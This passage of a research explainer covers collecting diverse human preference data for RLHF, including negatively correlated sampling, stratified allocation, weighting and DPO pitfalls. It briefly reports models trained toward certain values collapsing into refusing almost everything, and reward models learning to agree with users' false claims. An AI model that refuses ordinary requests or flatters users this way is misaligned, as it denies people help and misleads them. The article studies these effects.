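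Each choice scored 1 for a secular-rational response, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional one, and a person's score was the average across their choices. The researchers scored self-expression and survival the same way. Most people were near the middle, but in every country a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values.

Twenty-one language models then answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced response each answer fell on. In English, nearly all the models were secular-rational and self-expressive. Forty-one percent of the people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions. The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some moved toward traditional and survival values.

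The 41 percent figure is not the share of people whom the models would satisfy, because the main analysis leaves out choices of the default Llama response, which Americans chose 61 percent of the time and Indians 35 percent. Some of the variety between people is also noise. If the two dimensions had equal shares of the prompts, a typical American's score on each rests on about three choices. Someone picking at random among the three remaining responses would score a third or lower 37 percent of the time and look like a traditionalist. The scoring was also harder on the models. A person who chose the balanced response got 0.5, but the judge almost always had to put a model's answer on one side, so an answer barely more secular than the balanced one scored 1.

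These problems make the survey weak evidence of how many people are poorly served. They matter less for the finding about candidate responses, because it is about what the models wrote. When a model produced four responses to a prompt, at least one was traditional only 15 percent of the time on average, and at least one favoured survival values 30 percent of the time.

### Negatively correlated sampling

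Developers usually draw candidate responses independently. If a model gives a traditional response with probability p, the chance that a set of n responses contains at least one is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each response to every prompt had a 4 percent chance of being traditional, a set of four would include a traditional response 15 percent of the time, as in the study. Reaching 60 percent would take 23 responses per prompt, far more than an annotator could sensibly compare. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably produce responses that expressed other values.

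In negatively correlated sampling, including one kind of response makes similar responses less likely to appear in the same set. Zhang and colleagues did this by having one model write all four responses together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Coverage rose from 15 to 60 percent for traditional values and from 30 to 53 percent for survival values, although the instruction mentions neither.

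For example, GPT-4o's four independent responses to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four responses together, one proposed talking through the task, another suggested working on it for five minutes, and a third said that life isn't all about productivity. These differences don't fit neatly on either Inglehart-Welzel dimension, so the method can also produce variety that nobody specified.

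Negative correlation alone can't explain the whole improvement. It helps most when a quarter of a model's responses to a prompt are traditional. Four independent draws then include a traditional response 68 percent of the time, while perfectly spread draws always include one. Even if every prompt allowed that much proportional improvement, coverage would rise from 15 percent to only 22. The instruction must therefore also have made traditional responses more common, as intended. This means that whoever words the instruction influences how often each value appears, and Chen and colleagues showed that such frequencies can change which response ranks first.

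Researchers disagree about how alike models' answers are in general. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests and reported heavy repetition within each model and between models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the study collected no human answers for comparison, so it can't show that the repetition is unusual. When they asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5 percent of the 750 responses included a river, but many rarer comparisons also appeared. They found that prompting reliably increased variety.

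The missing human baseline matters less to a dataset builder, because annotators can choose only among the responses they see. If the builder draws four responses independently from that pool, all four will include a river about 42 percent of the time, and annotators' choices among them can't show whether anyone would prefer a metaphor without one.

### Can a model learn the missing preferences?

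Zhang and colleagues next tested whether more varied candidates improve what a model learns. They took the opening prompts of 6,071 PRISM conversations and prepared three sets of candidate responses. Llama 3.3 70B wrote one set with independent sampling and another with negatively correlated sampling. The third set was PRISM's original responses from 21 models.

GPT-4o stood in for the annotators and always applied one fixed preference, such as choosing the most traditional response. This removed human disagreement from the experiment, so the three datasets differed mainly in their candidates. The researchers then adapted two Llama models in four ways:

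- Prompt steering showed the model ten example choices without retraining it.
- Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate the chosen responses.
- DPO trained it on pairs of chosen and rejected responses.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, rewarded it when the judge preferred its response to one from the dataset.

To measure success, GPT-4o compared each adapted model's responses with the original model's. A win rate of 50 percent means that the adapted model expressed the target value no more than before. These are the results for the smaller Llama model after DPO:

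| Target value | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Asking one model for diverse values helped far more than adding twenty models. Across the three methods that retrain the model, win rates were 43 to 68 percent with independent candidates and mostly 70 to 90 percent with negatively correlated ones. Secular-rational values improved least, perhaps because the models already favoured them. Prompt steering produced smaller gains overall, and the smaller model failed to learn survival values from it with any of the three sets.

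Part of the gap in the GRPO results may come from a difference in the training penalty. With independent candidates, models trained toward traditional or survival values tended to collapse into refusals, and some answered "no" to almost everything. To prevent this, the researchers penalised drift from the original model up to eight times as strongly as with the negatively correlated set. A strong penalty itself keeps the win rate near 50 percent. The DPO results in the table don't have this problem, because the penalty was the same throughout.

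Using the same judge to label the data and grade the results is reasonable for testing whether a model can learn a preference, because even the judge's mistakes are part of the preference the model has to learn. The judge agreed with hand labels 85.8 percent of the time on traditional versus secular-rational values and 78.3 percent of the time on survival versus self-expression. But the experiment doesn't show that people with traditional values would like the adapted model.

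The judge's instructions contain value judgments too. They associate survival values with a "relatively ethnocentric outlook and low levels of trust and tolerance", a description based on the World Values Survey's website. A pensioner who wants cautious advice about her savings cares about economic security but may not be intolerant. If a developer used this judge in place of annotators like her, the model could learn a stereotype of what they want.

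### What Community Alignment covers

The researchers used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose among four responses at each turn of a conversation and explained 44 percent of their choices in writing. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so users of the dataset can see how people's preferences differ on the same prompt.

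Community Alignment has gaps on the other two families of axes. Each country has a subset balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but the researchers could not balance education, and every annotator had to know some English. They recorded political orientation but did not balance on it. In the American sample, 33 percent leaned left and 17 percent leaned right. This imbalance matters because the dataset is meant to capture disagreement between traditional and secular values.

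The researchers had Llama write the prompts that many annotators shared, and told it to avoid politics, physical health, human rights, and mental or emotional health. Those instructions would probably have excluded a prompt like the grieving user's. Annotators could raise such subjects in their own prompts, which the researchers encouraged them to base on their values. For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues kept only the annotators' own prompts when they compared PLURAL with Community Alignment.

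Developers who can measure a preference are not obliged to satisfy it. Zhang and colleagues don't recommend steering models toward "any and all preferences" or deploying a model optimized for one end of either dimension. They see learning diverse preferences as an intermediate step. Someone still has to decide whether an assistant should become more deferential to authority for users who like that, because the answer can't be derived from the dataset. Zhang and colleagues also call their positive result weaker than their negative one, because they tested negatively correlated sampling only on the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions.

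### Refusal, deference and other behaviours

Four responses can express different values and still all be confident, polite and 150 words long, in which case a developer learns nothing from them about preferences for confidence, politeness or length. Several behaviours therefore need their own axes, and most need particular prompts because the better behaviour depends on the situation.

| Axis | How two responses could differ | Prompts to include |
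|---|---|---|
| Refusal | One declines and the other helps | Dangerous requests, and harmless ones that sound dangerous |
| Deference | One accepts the user's claim and the other challenges it | True, false and disputed claims |
| Uncertainty | One admits doubt and the other is definite | Questions with known and unknown answers |
| Length | One has two sentences and the other five paragraphs | Quick questions and requests for explanation |
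| Format | One uses prose and the other a bulleted list | Personal letters and step-by-step instructions |
| Clear failure | One is sound and the other is wrong or off-topic | Questions whose answers annotators can check |

Refusal shows why the prompts matter. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, Movva and colleagues found that refusing lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. In the strongest examples, the model correctly refused a toxic request, and voters mostly chose the unsafe alternative. In Anthropic's early RLHF data, however, helping with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points. A developer who wants an assistant to refuse only dangerous requests needs examples of both refusing and helping, for both dangerous and harmless prompts, and annotators who understand what they are supposed to judge.

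In Anthropic's early data, annotators disliked responses that expressed doubt or deflected the question, which lowered the win rate by 14 points. This preference is sensible if the assistant knows the answer. But a dataset with few questions that nobody can answer gives little evidence that admitting doubt is ever better.

Deference is easy to miss even in a dataset designed for variety. In Community Alignment, asking for diverse values evidently did not make responses vary much in how far they agree with the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) scored responses on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. The preferred response and the alternative had the same score in 69.8 percent of Community Alignment pairs, compared with 51.8 percent in data from LMArena and 39.6 percent in Anthropic's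 early data.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also separated claims by whether they deserved agreement. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, LMArena voters chose the more agreeable response more often, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, annotators chose the less agreeable response more often, by 2.3 points. The difference could come from the people, the prompts or the instructions, so it doesn't prove that one group of annotators is more easily flattered. But it shows why a single average for deference is a poor guide. If most users' claims in a dataset are true, annotators will rightly reward agreement, and a model may learn to agree with false claims as well.

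People care about format and length, even though these look trivial beside moral disagreements. In Community Alignment, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's win rate by 48 points, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent of annotators prefer paragraphs. Individual annotators differed more on this feature than on any other examined in the dataset.

Clear failures become rarer in independent samples as models improve, so a developer may have to add them deliberately. To check that annotators were paying attention during their training for Community Alignment, the researchers sometimes showed them one relevant response and three absurd ones, such as a recipe in answer to a request for a school essay. A fluent answer with the wrong dose of a medicine would be more useful than the recipe for training a reward model, provided that the annotators could spot the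 error.

A developer who wants more ideas for axes can look at choices people have already made. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) used a language model to suggest reasons for people's choices in 33,000 conversations, which produced categories such as "likes concise responses". But this method can find only preferences that the candidate responses made visible.

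### Changing one behaviour at a time

Two responses that differ on the intended axis may also differ on others. Suppose a user claims that vitamin C cures colds. A response that challenges the claim will usually be longer than one that accepts it, because it has to explain the objection. If annotators choose the response that accepts the claim, they may have preferred it because it agrees with the user or because it is shorter.

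A developer can reduce this problem by editing one response instead of generating two. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) provides templates for prompting a language model to make a response better or worse on one named attribute, while keeping the changes focused on that attribute. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also uses pairs that differ mainly in one attribute, but warns that the edits can accidentally change others. A developer should therefore compare the length, format and accuracy of the two versions, and rewrite or discard pairs with unintended differences.

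If one axis can't stay fixed, the developer can vary it separately. For the vitamin C claim, the four candidates could be a short agreement, a long agreement, a short challenge and a long challenge. Of the six possible pairs, two differ only in deference, two only in length, and two in both. An annotator who picks the short challenge prefers it to the short agreement, which differs only in deference, and to the long challenge, which differs only in length. The developer can then distinguish annotators who consistently want brevity from those who want agreement.

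This design becomes impractical as the developer adds axes. Six axes with two strata each make 64 versions of a response, too many for an annotator to compare. A more realistic plan is to vary two axes at a time, choosing the pairs most likely to be confused, such as deference with length or refusal with uncertainty.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* adds another safeguard by placing two responses under an unrelated question and labelling them a tie. If only one response has bullet points, the tie trains the reward model to give bullet points no credit when the content is irrelevant.

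Irrelevant responses are a particular risk when a developer asks for diverse values. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, although 75 percent of annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-wing. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. The annotators were probably rejecting an unwanted digression, but a reward model could learn to penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it. An editor who checks that every candidate answers the question would catch many such cases.

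### Candidates unlike the assistant's own answers

Some varied candidates will also be unlike anything the deployed assistant would write. If the assistant never gives religious advice, having annotators compare a prayer with a secular response doesn't help the developer choose between two secular drafts that the assistant does write. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) makes the related point that a model's performance on a fixed set of responses can't, in general, show how it will behave when it writes its own.

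The mismatch can also grow during training. As *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the assistant's responses gradually become less like those the reward model was trained on. If the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, its estimates become less reliable on the new responses, and even unlimited data of the original kind wouldn't fix this.

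The effect of training on responses from other sources, rather than the model's own, depends on the model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared training on a model's own responses with training on a fixed collection from other sources. They measured each trained model's win rate against reference answers, corrected for length. Llama 3 8B's win rate rose 9.5 points with its own responses and 3.1 with the fixed collection. Zephyr, which started much weaker, gained 5.6 points with its own responses and 12.7 with the fixed collection. After one round on the fixed collection, however, Zephyr gained more from its own responses (12.5 points) than from further training on the fixed collection (3.0 points).

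Sun and colleagues conclude that diverse candidates help early in training and high-quality ones help later. Their labels came from a preference model instead of people, and they were not testing diversity of values, so a developer can't use the result to decide how many religious and secular responses to include. The result does support collecting varied candidates first and then adding comparisons between the assistant's own responses.

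Community Alignment mixes the two kinds at the first turn of each conversation, where annotators saw three responses from negatively correlated sampling and one default response from Llama. The default shows the developer where people prefer the model's usual response. If annotators rarely choose any of the three alternatives for a prompt, the developer can use the next round of comparisons to test smaller differences between ordinary answers. If believers regularly choose the spiritual response to the grieving user, the developer has found a preference that default responses alone would not have revealed.

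## Dividing a fixed number of comparisons among the cells

Suppose a developer can pay for 12,000 comparisons and has chosen six axes: five countries, two sexes, four age bands, three levels of education, ten topics and four behaviours. These make 5 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 10 × 4 = 4,800 cells, so an even split would give each cell 2.5 comparisons. Giving every cell 100, enough for a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, would take 480,000 comparisons.

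One annotator can fill many cells, which makes the problem a little smaller than it looks. The axes for people make 120 cells, and those for prompts and responses make 40. If 300 annotators each make one comparison in each of the 40, the developer needs only two or three people for each of the 120. But one person's choices tend to resemble one another. If the correlation between any two choices by the same person is 0.1, the 12,000 comparisons estimate the average preference only about as precisely as 2,450 comparisons each made by a different person.

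### Getting by with fewer cells

The developer can merge strata. Using only two age bands, two levels of education and five topics would leave 800 cells with 15 comparisons each. Merging does little damage if a pilot shows that the merged groups choose alike, but a lot if one stratum is small and unusual. For example, questions about self-harm would make up a very small share of a general health category.

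Another option is to match each axis separately and ignore the combinations. This leaves only 28 strata to fill, and every comparison counts toward six of them. With equal quotas, each country gets 2,400 comparisons and each topic 1,200. However, a combination can be empty even when all the quotas are full, for example if every older annotator lives in the same country. Assigning prompts to annotators at random prevents empty combinations of annotator characteristics and topics, but not of two annotator characteristics.

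A compromise is to cross only the axes that are likely to interact, so that the effect of one depends on the other. Whether people like a refusal depends on what the user asked for, so topic should be crossed with behaviour, giving 40 cells of 300 comparisons. The same comparisons could also be divided by country and topic into 50 cells of 240. A simple statistical model with the six axes and these two interactions requires 85 estimates, compared with 4,800 for the full set of cells. The choice of interactions is a guess without pilot data like DIVE's, where crossing age with ethnicity mattered but crossing age with gender did not.

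The developer can also guarantee each cell a minimum number of comparisons. Reserving 100 for each of the 40 combinations of topic and behaviour uses 4,000 and leaves 8,000 to distribute by some other rule. A reward model applies some of what it learns from one cell to others, so having few comparisons in a cell isn't always a problem. But without any data from a cell, nobody can check whether the model has learned what people prefer in it.

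### Proportional, equal and Neyman allocation

Once the strata are fixed, the developer needs a rule for dividing the comparisons among them. For example, a single axis might have three strata that hold 80, 15 and 5 percent of the target population. Suppose 90 percent of people in the largest stratum prefer response A to response B, and people in each of the other two are evenly divided. The standard deviation of a choice within a stratum is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share who choose A, so it is 0.3 in the largest stratum and 0.5 in the others.

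Proportional allocation copies the population's shares, and equal allocation ignores them. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician who put stratified sampling on a firm footing, gives more comparisons to strata that are large or divided:

comparisons for stratum h = budget × (W_h × S_h) / (sum of W × S over all strata)

W_h is the stratum's share of the population and S_h is its standard deviation. Here the products W_h S_h are 0.24, 0.075 and 0.025, which sum to 0.34, so the largest stratum gets 0.24/0.34 of the comparisons. The table also includes a square-root rule, which allocates comparisons in proportion to the square root of each stratum's share. The margins of error are in percentage points and assume that every comparison comes from a different person and that the developer weights the strata by their population shares.

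| Rule | 80% stratum | 15% stratum | 5% stratum | Margin, whole population | Margin, 5% stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9,600 | 1,800 | 600 | 0.62 | 4.0 |
| Equal | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.78 | 1.5 |
| Neyman | 8,471 | 2,647 | 882 | 0.61 | 3.3 |
| Square root | 7,130 | 3,087 | 1,783 | 0.63 | 2.3 |

Proportional allocation gives a sample that matches the population's makeup, so it needs no weights. Equal allocation is best for comparing groups or learning about each one separately. Neyman allocation minimizes the variance of the overall average for a fixed budget (*TS-Neyman*, 2026). In this example the gain is small, since a Neyman sample of about 11,400 is as precise as a proportional sample of 12,000. The rules differ much more in how well they measure the smallest stratum, where the square-root rule nearly halves the proportional rule's margin of error with almost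 no loss of precision in the overall average.

Studies of AI evaluation have also found moderate gains. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) compared ways of choosing benchmark questions for measuring a model's performance. Equal and proportional allocation reduced the mean squared error to about 91 percent of its value under random selection, and approximate Neyman allocation reduced it to 83.7 percent. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculated that using different sampling rates in two strata could save up to 12.9 percent of human reviews when an AI judge predicted people's ratings well in one stratum and badly in the other. Both results are about estimating an average score. A reward model has to predict many separate choices, so the benefit for training could be quite different.

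Neyman's formula also needs standard deviations that nobody knows in advance. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes estimating them from a small first sample and then allocating the remaining comparisons. But a small sample can give misleading estimates. If 90 percent of a stratum prefers A, ten comparisons will all favour A about 35 percent of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the formula allocates no more comparisons to that stratum. Guaranteeing each stratum a minimum number of comparisons prevents this. *TS-Neyman* instead keeps updating its estimates as the labels arrive. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses automatic scores to predict where people's judgments will vary. In one of its datasets, human outcomes did not vary at all in the five lowest-scoring strata, so labels collected there could have been used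 in other strata.

Sending labels to wherever people disagree causes a more serious problem for a reward model. Suppose the 5 percent stratum is a community in which 99 percent reject response A. Its standard deviation is only about 0.1, so Neyman allocation would give it 187 comparisons, or 1.6 percent of the budget. That is enough to measure the community's opinion, but if the developer trains on the comparisons without weighting them, the community has less than a third of the influence its size would give it.

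### ToolRM's balanced sampling

Equal allocation often fails because some cells don't contain enough examples. *One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that deals with this, used in training ToolRM. ToolRM is a family of reward models that judge how well an assistant uses software tools, such as a function that looks up flights.

The researchers drew tasks from seven existing datasets and had five language models respond to them. A program scored each response from 0 to 1 by comparing its tool calls with a known correct answer, so the pairs needed no human annotators. This produced far more pairs than they wanted to train on. They chose 30,000 of them in six steps:

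1. Calculate each pair's preference intensity, the difference between the two responses' scores, and assign the pair to one of ten equal bands.
2. Group the pairs by source dataset and intensity band, which allows up to 70 groups.
3. Sort each group by complexity, measured as the number of tool calls in the correct answer plus the number of arguments they contain.
4. Arrange the groups from smallest to largest.
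5. Divide the remaining quota by the number of remaining groups. If the smallest of these groups has no more pairs than that average, take all of it and repeat the step. Otherwise, split the remaining quota evenly among the groups that are left.
6. Fill each group's quota with its most complex pairs.

With a quota of 12,000 pairs and four groups of 1,000, 2,500, 8,000 and 30,000, the average is 3,000 per group, so the procedure takes all 1,000 pairs from the first group. The remaining 11,000 average about 3,667 across the other three groups, so it takes all 2,500 from the second. The last two groups then supply 4,250 each, which makes the four shares as equal as the supply allows.

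The version of ToolRM trained on this selection averaged 79.8 percent accuracy across the categories of a tool-use benchmark, compared with 74.3 percent for one trained on a random selection of the same size. It is unclear how much of the gain came from balance, because the random selection was also less complex, with an average score of 4.43 instead of 5.83. In a separate test, accuracy peaked at 30,000 pairs and was lower with 40,000, which Li and colleagues attribute to falling complexity. A third dataset, balanced but no more complex than the random one, would have separated the effect of balance from that of complexity.

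Someone using human annotators would also have to change the intensity axis. ToolRM's developers knew how far apart two responses were before selecting the pair, but with human annotators the gap is known only after they have compared the responses. A small pilot or an existing reward model could give a rough estimate of it in advance.

### What it costs to change the weights afterwards

A developer who has collected equal numbers of comparisons from each stratum can still train the reward model to reflect the population by weighting each comparison's contribution to the training loss. The weight is the stratum's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. The weights for the three strata are 2.4 (0.80 / 0.333), 0.45 and 0.15.

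Weighting costs precision because a few heavily weighted comparisons dominate the result. A rule of thumb from the survey statistician Leslie Kish estimates how much:

design effect = n × (sum of squared weights) / (sum of weights)²

For the equal sample this is (2.4² + 0.45² + 0.15²) / 3, or about 2, so the 12,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 6,000 for estimating the population's average preference. Kish's rule assumes that all strata are equally divided in their preferences. In this example people in the largest stratum mostly agree, so the loss is smaller, and the sample is equivalent to a proportional one of about 7,600 comparisons.

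Weighting in the opposite direction reduces the effective sample size more. If the developer collects a proportional sample and later decides that the three groups should have equal influence, each comparison from the smallest group has to count sixteen times as much as one from the largest. The design effect is 3.1, and the effective size drops to about 3,900. The square-root sample loses less either way, with an effective size of about 10,200 for proportional influence and 8,800 for equal influence. It is therefore a sensible choice for a developer who has to start collecting before it is settled whom the dataset should represent.

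### Allocation is a vote

Unless a developer uses weights, each group's share of the labels is its share of the vote, which is why a miniature and an equal split can favour different responses. Suppose 70 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B prefer a certain response to its alternative. If a is the share of labels that come from group A, the response wins this share of the comparisons:

0.7a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.5a

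The response wins more than half of its comparisons with the alternative only if the first cell supplies more than 60 percent of them. With a 50:50 split between the two cells, it wins 45 percent, and its Bradley-Terry reward is 0.20 lower than the alternative's. With a 70:30 split, it wins 55 percent, and its reward is 0.20 higher.

Such reversals are possible only when the groups fall on opposite sides of 50 percent. If 55 percent of group B also preferred the response, every mixture would favour it. When a reversal is possible, a developer can use pilot data to calculate the tipping point for group A's share, which is (0.5 − B's support) / (A's support − B's support). If the planned share is close to that point, a small change in recruitment could change the result, so the developer should choose the shares deliberately.

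In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences, and varied each group's share of the data. With equal shares, a single reward model predicted the two groups' choices with 66.8 and 70.4 percent accuracy. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy for the second fell to 48.8 percent, no better than guessing. At a ratio of ten to one it was 42 percent. Most of the drop came between 1:1 and 2:1, as one would expect if the model works like a majority vote, since enlarging an existing majority doesn't change the winner. Real groups agree about many things, so their losses would probably be smaller.

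These votes also don't record how strongly people feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three equally large groups. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. But medium summaries beat each alternative 50.3 percent of the time, so DPO favours them even though no group strongly prefers them.

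### Protecting the smaller group

One response to these problems is to change the training objective. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimize the loss of whichever group the model currently fits worst. (Their method is also abbreviated GRPO but is unrelated to group relative policy optimization.) The algorithm gives each group a weight. It repeatedly multiplies each weight by an exponential of that group's loss, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.9 and 0.5, one update with a step size of 1 moves the weights to 60 and 40 percent.

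This method does more than correct for group size. In simulations where the groups differed only in size, giving the smaller group's comparisons more weight achieved much of the improvement. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, weighting by size did nothing, while the new method still helped. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023) also notes that counting every group's loss equally doesn't guarantee equal performance.

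Ramesh and colleagues also tested the method on opinion-poll answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, treating the most common answer in each country as the preferred response. It improved accuracy for the worst-performing country and narrowed the gaps between countries. However, the prompt named the country, so the test doesn't show that one assistant can satisfy all five countries without being given the user's location. The researchers acknowledge that the method can lower average performance, and that it helps little when groups are already balanced and equally hard to learn.

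Some groups are also hard to fit because their members disagree. Even a perfect model has a loss of 0.69 on an evenly split group, compared with 0.33 on one split 90 to 10. A method that always prioritizes the group with the highest loss may keep adding weight to the divided group even when its fit cannot improve.

Chakraborty and colleagues prefer separate reward models. Their algorithm starts with one model per group and assigns each annotator to the model that best explains that person's choices. It then retrains each model on its own annotators and repeats both steps. In their simulation, every annotator was in the correct group after four rounds. They then train the assistant to raise the reward of whichever group's reward is lowest, an objective called max-min. In one test, this assistant beat the original model 57.5 percent of the time by one group's standards and 60 percent by the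 other's. An assistant trained on a single reward model, with ten times as many annotators from the first group, won 55.1 and 45.1 percent of the time. These rates come from GPT-4's judgments on only 50 prompts.

Shirali and colleagues object that preference data can't show which group is worst off. Adding the same amount to all of one group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but it can change the max-min answer:

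| | Group A's reward | Group B's reward | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response X | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Response Y | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Response X, with 10 added for B | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Response Y, with 10 added for B | 1 | 12 | 1 |

Max-min picks Y in the first version and X in the second, even though the comparisons would be identical. The average picks X both times. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards avoids this problem, and they recommend the plain average. This is a strong objection to treating max-min's choice as something the data can determine. A developer can still use max-min after choosing a common starting point, such as giving the current assistant's answer a reward of zero for every group. Max-min then favours the group that has gained least, which is a defensible aim that somebody still has to choose.

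### Recording who made each choice

Shirali and colleagues also show that nobody can recover the average of the groups' rewards from anonymous, pooled comparisons. If 60 percent of choices favour a response, everyone may slightly prefer it, or 60 percent of people may love it while the rest hate it.

Asking the same people more than once helps to distinguish these cases. If everyone chooses a given response with 60 percent probability, independently each time, two answers from one person will match 52 percent of the time, but if the population consists of two firm camps, they will nearly always match. Shirali and colleagues design a correction to DPO that needs only a second comparison labelled by the same annotator. An arbitrary ID number would be enough to link the two comparisons, without any information about the annotator's age, country or beliefs.

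With more information, such as individual annotators' labels, a developer could train a reward model for each type of person, or one that predicts the whole spread of opinion. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends publishing these labels for this reason. According to Jha, few preference datasets include them for comparisons that several people judged. PRISM has one participant per conversation, so no two people rated the same item.

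A budget of 12,000 labels could cover 12,000 pairs of responses once, or 2,400 pairs five times. Labeling more pairs covers more situations, while repeated labels show where people disagree. Reserving a tenth of the budget for repeats would give 240 pairs five labels each and leave enough to label another 10,800 pairs once.

Two other proposals need less information about annotators. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to choose as a sign of how strongly they feel, and recovers the average preference from anonymous data. It assumes everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, and its tests used simulated preferences and an existing dataset of choices between rewards at different times, not chatbot responses. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, estimate what mixtures of opinion could have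 produced the comparisons, and train the assistant to reflect them proportionally. If 60 percent of people favour one style of poem and 40 percent another, users would get both styles in those proportions, which is attractive for poems but would not be for drug doses.

### How often each pair is compared

The allocation among pairs of responses can also change what an assistant learns, even if every group has the right share. In Chen and colleagues' example, which used a relative of DPO, sampling one response more often changed the ranking. Shirali and colleagues show the same effect for DPO itself, with two equally large groups and three responses. Averaged over the two groups, the reward is 4.5 for the first response, 5 for the second and 4 for the third. When the third makes up 2 percent of the sampled responses and the other two are equally common, DPO correctly favours the second, but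 at 4 percent it favours the first.

This happens because the first two responses almost tie in direct comparisons, with the second winning 50.2 percent of the time, but the first beats the third 57 percent of the time and the second beats it only 52 percent. Every extra comparison with the third response therefore favours the first. Collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't change this. These numbers are invented, but when Shirali and colleagues modelled an opinion poll about buying electric cars, a moderate change in how often each answer appeared also altered which one came first.

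That problem arises because people disagree, but *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) identifies another that occurs even when everyone has the same preferences. DPO trains the model to fit the comparisons as closely as possible, counting each pair as many times as it appears in the data. If the model can't fit every pair, it will fit rare pairs less well in order to fit common ones better.

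In one example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second is best. The model has a single adjustable number, and raising it makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, the model can learn that the first is better than the third only by raising this number, which also makes the best response less likely. The model ends up worse than before training, even with unlimited data and no labelling errors. If most comparisons are between the first two responses, it learns the right order. With the other two pairs equally common, it learns the wrong order once comparisons of the first and third make up about 65 percent of the data.

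The example proves that such reversals can happen, but real language models have billions of adjustable numbers, so it doesn't show that reversals are common. Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an extra variable for each response in the data. These variables absorb preferences that the model can't express, so the model doesn't have to distort its other choices. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the UltraFeedback dataset and tested how often it favoured the better response on a separate benchmark. AuxDPO improved accuracy by 32 percent relative to the starting model, and DPO improved it by 14 percent. This supports the remedy, but the researchers didn't vary the pair counts in these datasets, so the comparison doesn't show how much balancing the pairs would help.

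Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how bad the results can get when people disagree. They define distortion as the best average satisfaction an assistant could achieve, divided by what it does achieve, so a distortion of 3 means users get, on average, a third of the satisfaction that was possible. They prove that the worst case for RLHF and DPO depends heavily on how the developer samples pairs. If the two responses in a pair are correlated and the assistant has to stay close to the original model, distortion can be arbitrarily large at any given level of noise in people's choices.

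This result is a reason for caution about negatively correlated sampling, which draws responses jointly rather than independently. But it describes a theoretical worst case, and Zhang and colleagues' experiments showed large practical gains from more varied candidates, so it doesn't justify going back to independent samples. It is still a reason to record how often each kind of response was compared with each other kind, and to check whether the learned ranking stays the same when those frequencies change.

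Gölz and colleagues find that an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, avoids this weakness. It looks for the mixture of responses that does best against its strongest rival in direct comparisons. It uses the win rate within each pair, so extra comparisons of a pair make that rate more precise without giving the pair more influence. The groups' shares of the labels still affect every win rate, so the method still requires allocating people carefully.

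### Choosing the most informative comparisons

A developer can choose the comparisons that would most improve the reward model, rather than choosing them to fill cells. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) describes each response by a list of numerical features, assumes that its reward is a weighted sum of them, and estimates the weights from people's choices.

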